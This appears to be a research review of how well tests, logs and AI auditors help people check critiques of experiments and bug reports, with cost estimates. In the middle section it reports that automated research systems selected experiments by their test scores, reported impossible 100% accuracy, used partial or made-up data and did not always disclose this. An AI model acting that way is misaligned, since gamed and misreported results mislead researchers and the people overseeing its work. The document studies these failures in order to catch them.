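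Automatic checks that traced each number to its source caught all 49 inconsistencies and none of the fabrications. The model flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 findings were based on wrong calculations. The model also flagged 12 of the 74 unaltered sets, and in 8 of these it found a real mistake Dong had made while building them.

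The method closest to a failing test, rerunning the programs and comparing their output with the report, caught 70 of the 74 faults. It missed four because the numbers were so close to zero that the error fell within the comparison's tolerance.

The third experiment used 280 small tables of physical measurements, half of them with a planted fault. A program with rules based on the tables' documentation caught 92 of the 140 faults, and the model flagged 65 of the faulty tables. Together they flagged 112. The model flagged 4 of the 140 clean tables, and the program flagged none.

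The program was better at finding faults that a simple rule can describe, such as duplicate rows or negative lengths, while the model was better at finding those that require some knowledge of the subject. In one table, the model flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres. The average was in a different unit.

Of the 28 faulty tables that neither flagged, 20 had some of their target values (the numbers a model would predict) shuffled among the rows. Each shuffled value is plausible on its own, so no rule about ranges or duplicates can detect the shuffling. A test could compare the table with its original source if the team still has that source.

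### What a failing test cannot show

Rerunning the programs exposed the fabrications because the programs themselves were correct. If a program is wrong, rerunning it gives the same wrong number that is in the log and the report. Tests can also miss a fault in the source of their expected values. If someone swapped two class names in the file that supplies both the training and test labels, the model would learn the swapped names and score well, and every test that takes its expected values from that file would pass.

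A test also cannot enforce a requirement that nobody has written down, and models are poor at guessing such requirements. Dong took 32 defective solutions that the auditors had missed and whose task descriptions did not seem to settle the right answer. A model saw the inputs on which each solution failed, but not the expected outputs, and guessed the missing rule. For 23 of the 32, its rule contradicted the hidden tests. When the auditor reread the solutions with the new rules, it correctly diagnosed the other 9 but none of these 23. The 9 came from only five programming problems, so the improvement could be due to chance.

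An experiment can also make a poor comparison when its code works perfectly. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) asked two systems that carry out research and write papers automatically, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, to choose four datasets from a list of twenty for testing their methods. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest group when the list showed the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18% when the list omitted the scores. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list.

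Both systems also let test scores influence which experiment they reported. The researchers gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system chose that candidate in 49% of trials, and in none when the scores were in their original order. This inflates the reported score, because the best of several test scores is partly luck. The code for each experiment could pass all its tests and the reported result would still be misleading.

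A test can catch some problems of this kind once someone has stated the rule. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so no method should have scored much above 80% or 70% on the full test set. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those runs and two others, it used only part of the data or made up its own, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. A test could check that the pipeline scores all 10,000 test items, or that no score exceeds the known limit.

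### What logs and code add

When a system chooses among several results, the record of what it ran can show the choice, but the final code doesn't. Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, look for four problems in automatically written research: a poor choice of dataset, data leakage, misuse of a metric, and choosing results by their test scores. For each problem, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the problem.

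| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Problems detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| False alarms | 44.3% | 30.0% |

Given only the paper, the model did little better than chance. Adding the logs and code helped most with leakage, where detection rose from 47% to 83% and false alarms fell from 56% to 22%. The researchers planted these leaks by editing the code and logs, so real ones may be harder to detect. For results selected by test score, detection rose from 32% to 67%, while false alarms stayed at about 25%.

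A false alarm rate of 30% is still high, and this auditor did not run anything. A reviewer that suspects leakage could check for it with a test like those in the previous section. For results chosen by their test scores, the evidence is the runs that the paper left out, so a reviewer needs the full logs and should cite those runs in the critique.

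## How much checking time does a failing test save a person?

In the closest direct comparison, developers took an average of 11 minutes to reproduce a deep-learning bug with a generated script and 26 minutes with only the bug report. All the bugs in that study were real, but someone checking a reviewer's critiques also has to reject the false ones. A brief literature search found no study that timed developers or researchers checking a mix of true and false critiques with and without a supplied test, either for experiment pipelines or for other code. The time saved on a whole batch of critiques is therefore an estimate.

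### RepGen's study of 27 developers

Shah and colleagues recruited 27 professional developers and AI engineers with a median of five years' experience in software and two in deep learning. Each person tried to reproduce two bugs from the RepGen benchmark. The researchers randomly chose 14 people to receive RepGen's script with each bug report, while the other 13 worked from the report alone.

| | Report and script | Report alone | Difference |
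|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reproduced | 96.4% | 73.1% | 23.35 ± 18.39 percentage points |
| Average time | 11.11 minutes | 25.73 minutes | 56.8% ± 16.8% less |

Developers succeeded in 27 of 28 attempts with a script and 19 of 26 without one. The true gap in success rates could be anywhere from about 5 to 42 percentage points. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation seems to treat the 54 attempts as independent even though each developer made two. The time saving is clearer, somewhere between 40% and 74%.

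Participants recorded their own times and mostly reported their own success, and execution logs were optional. The researchers define the time as how long a successful reproduction took, so the average for the group without scripts may leave out its seven failures. If so, the real saving would be larger.

The participants' notes suggest that the script saved time by reducing trial and error. One developer with a script ran it, confirmed the version of TensorFlow and saw the expected error. Another, without a script, tried several inputs that all failed because of unrelated array shape mismatches. With a script, participants also reported 43% less frustration and 26% less mental demand.

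The study measured how long it takes to reproduce a known bug, not to judge a suspected one. Shah and colleagues had already reproduced every bug in the benchmark, so a developer who saw the expected error could safely stop. A test for a false critique can also produce the expected error, so a developer judging a critique can't safely stop there. The 26 minutes also isn't a measure of how long it takes to judge a critique written in prose, since a reader who knows the code can sometimes dismiss one without running anything.

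### What happens to AI-generated tests in real projects

Bug trackers provide some evidence about reports that may be false. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. The researchers used language models to label how reporters had used AI and whether maintainers had confirmed the bug.

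The odds that maintainers would confirm a bug were 2.25 times as high when AI helped reproduce it. There was no such difference when AI helped write the report. Real bugs are also easier to reproduce, so the higher odds don't prove that a reproduction makes maintainers' verdicts faster or better. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.1% of the others, so they could not trust the AI-generated ones without checking.

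Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had discovered, after following their own advice to make each report reproducible and verify its claims. Maintainers confirmed 37 (about 70%) and had not yet reached a verdict on 14. Across the whole dataset, the confirmation rate was 26%. But some of the time the maintainers saved was time the researchers had spent before submitting. A team that runs its own reviewer has to do both the researchers' work and the maintainers', so it saves time only if software does most of the checking.

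### AnyPoC's campaign and the six security companies

AnyPoC's bug-finding campaign is the best example of software doing most of the checking. Three of the paper's authors used AnyPoC to narrow about 2,700 reports to 121 new bugs. Developers had confirmed 108 of these bugs and fixed 92, and had not yet ruled on the other 13.

The projects also adopted 46 of the tests as regression tests, which they rerun to check that fixed bugs have not returned. This saves maintainers some of the work of writing tests, a benefit that checking hours don't measure.

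Zhao and colleagues do not say how many hours the three authors spent or how many tests they read. They compare their campaign, which had three people for 2,700 reports, with one by Anthropic, which hired six security companies to check 1,900 possible vulnerabilities. Maintainers had fixed 97 of those at the time. The campaign by Zhao and colleagues seems to have taken far less labor, but this was not a controlled comparison, and the two campaigns differed in more than their use of tests.

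The 2,700 figure counts every report that went into AnyPoC, which rejected most of them automatically, while the 1,900 figure counts only findings for people to check. A fairer comparison would use the number of AnyPoC's reports that came with a test, but the paper does not give it. We also can't usefully compare three people with six companies without knowing how many hours each worked.

The companies also had more to do for each finding. According to Anthropic's (2026) vulnerability dashboard, they reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, and write the report for the maintainers. By November 2, 2026, they had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them valid. AnyPoC's campaign produced far fewer real bugs to write up.

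The number of fixes is also a poor measure of the companies' work, because maintainers need time to fix the vulnerabilities reported to them. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects by May 22, according to dashboard figures copied in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November, maintainers had fixed 629 of the vulnerabilities disclosed up to then.

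Anthropic's campaign shows that checking can remain a bottleneck even when few reports are false. Its models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, about six times as many as the companies had reviewed, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace of disclosure.

### A cost model for 1,000 reports

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 reports describe real defects. Suppose a person takes an hour to check a report in prose and ten minutes to check one with a test, and always reaches the right verdict. These assumptions are not based on measurements.

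Checking every report in prose takes 1,000 hours and finds all 50 defects. At the rates in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, AnyPoC with Codex would produce about 72 tests, 33 of them for real defects. Checking only the reports with tests takes

72 × 10 minutes = 12 hours.

The other 17 real defects have no test, so nobody sees them. AnyPoC with Codex cost an average of $2.61 per report in the experiment, or about $2,600 for the whole batch.

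Most of the saving comes from skipping 928 reports, which saves 928 hours. Checking the other 72 faster saves only 60. Discarding 928 reports at random would also save 928 hours, but it would lose about 46 of the 50 defects instead of 17. The tests are therefore useful mainly because they help people choose which reports to read.

An hour per prose report may be too high an estimate. Developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, interviewed for *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), said they took 10 to 20 minutes to check a warning from a static analyser, a program that looks for suspicious code without running it. At 20 minutes each, checking 1,000 prose reports would take about 333 hours.

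Ten minutes per test may be too short. Developers needed about that long, 11 minutes, with RepGen's scripts, but those developers did not have to decide whether the expected behaviour was right. At an hour per test, the 72 tests would take 72 hours, still far less than the 333 hours needed for the prose reports at 20 minutes each. The saving would disappear only if each test took about four and a half hours to check, or almost 14 hours if a prose report takes an hour.

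The number of tests is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for AnyPoC's rate on false reports implies between 48 and 130 tests in the batch, which would take 8 to 22 hours to check at ten minutes each.

The saving is much smaller for a team that wants to find all 50 defects. That team would also have to read the 928 untested reports, which brings the total to 940 hours, only 6% less than reading every report in prose. Even that saving disappears if a test takes as long to check as a prose report.

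The saving can also disappear if the test writer rarely declines to write a test. The 959 tests that Claude Code wrote without AnyPoC would take 160 hours to check at ten minutes each, but more than 1,000 hours at over 63 minutes each. Ten minutes would probably not be enough, because so few of those tests are valid.

### How the base rate changes the saving

The table repeats the calculation for AnyPoC with Codex at other base rates, again with ten minutes per test and an hour per prose report, assuming that AnyPoC's rates stay the same. The last column is the time needed to read all the untested reports divided by the number of real defects among them.

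| Real defects in 1,000 reports | Tests | Hours to check the tests | Real defects without a test | Hours of reading per untested defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 8 | 3 | 277 |
| 50 | 72 | 12 | 17 | 54 |
| 200 | 165 | 27 | 69 | 12 |
| 500 | 349 | 58 | 172 | 4 |

Checking only the tests takes far less than 1,000 hours at every base rate, but the number of missed defects grows quickly as the base rate rises. When only 1% of reports are real, reading the untested ones takes 277 hours for each defect found, and few teams would spend that long. When half are real, it takes about four hours. A team about to publish a result might be willing to spend four hours to find a fault in its pipeline, in which case it should read the untested reports too.

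A more accurate reviewer therefore makes it harder to justify ignoring reports without tests.

### Does evidence improve the verdict?

The cost model assumes that whoever checks a report always judges it correctly. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how evidence affects such judgements, using language models in place of people. Six models reviewed fixes that GPT-5.4, a stronger model, had written for real issues. They could accept a fix, reject it or mark it as uncertain.

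Some of the evidence consisted of organised notes on what the task required and what the fix might have missed. Nobody had checked whether the notes were right. When GPT-4.1 saw only the code change, it caught 27% of the defective fixes in a first set of 32 and rejected almost none of the good ones. With the notes, it caught 91% of the defective fixes but also rejected 86% of the good ones.

The researchers then gave the models the results of running the projects' official tests. The table shows what happened on the other 122 fixes.

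| Reviewing model | Defects caught: notes | Defects caught: test results | Good fixes rejected: notes | Good fixes rejected: test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% | 96% | 66% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 91% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 90% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

Five of the six models improved on both measures, and model size did not predict which would do best. But the researchers also used the official tests to decide which fixes counted as defective, so the test results nearly gave the models the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the improvement as an upper bound. Even with the test results, the smallest model sometimes rejected a good fix because it misread a pass as a failure. When a test result is enough to decide whether a fix is good, it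 is safer for a program to apply the result directly than for a model to interpret it.

A real reviewer has no official tests, so the researchers also tried generated ones. They kept a test only if it failed on the code before the fix, and then ran it on the fixed code. When the test still failed, the fix was defective 82% of the time, which is only modest evidence because about 74% of all fixes in this set were defective. When the test passed, the fix was good only 30% of the time.

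The complete system, which combined generated tests, simple automatic checks and a small reviewing model, caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the good fixes. The reviewing model, which handled the cases the checks left open, made 19 of the 21 wrongful rejections. Running a test can greatly improve a verdict, but the gain depends on how good the test is.

### An experiment with 288 researchers

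People may respond to evidence differently from models. The largest relevant experiment with people gave them a general assistant instead of tests. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and randomly assigned each team to work without AI, to use ChatGPT as it liked, or to let ChatGPT do the work with little human input. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social-science paper, look for coding errors and propose further checks.

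| | People only | People with ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams with ChatGPT were no better or faster at reproducing results than teams without it, and they found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the paper's claims. After adjusting for differences between the teams, those with ChatGPT found about one fewer major error per team, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The difference in minor errors was small enough to be due to chance.

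The experiment took place in 2024, with models far weaker than today's, so the results for teams led by ChatGPT are out of date. The results for people using an assistant may hold up better, since people can still rely too much on a stronger model. In later discussions, participants with ChatGPT said it had sped up their work, but the recorded times showed no speedup. A study of failing tests should therefore measure time and correct verdicts directly instead of asking people whether the tests helped.

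Finding errors was also hard without AI. Across all three groups, teams missed an average of about 85% of the errors that Brodeur and colleagues already knew about. Judging a critique should be easier, because it tells the reader where to look. Still, the model of checking time assumes that a person who reads 1,000 prose reports will recognise all 50 real defects, which is probably too generous. If readers recognised only two thirds, they would spend 1,000 hours to find about 33, the same number that AnyPoC's tests could reveal in 12 hours.
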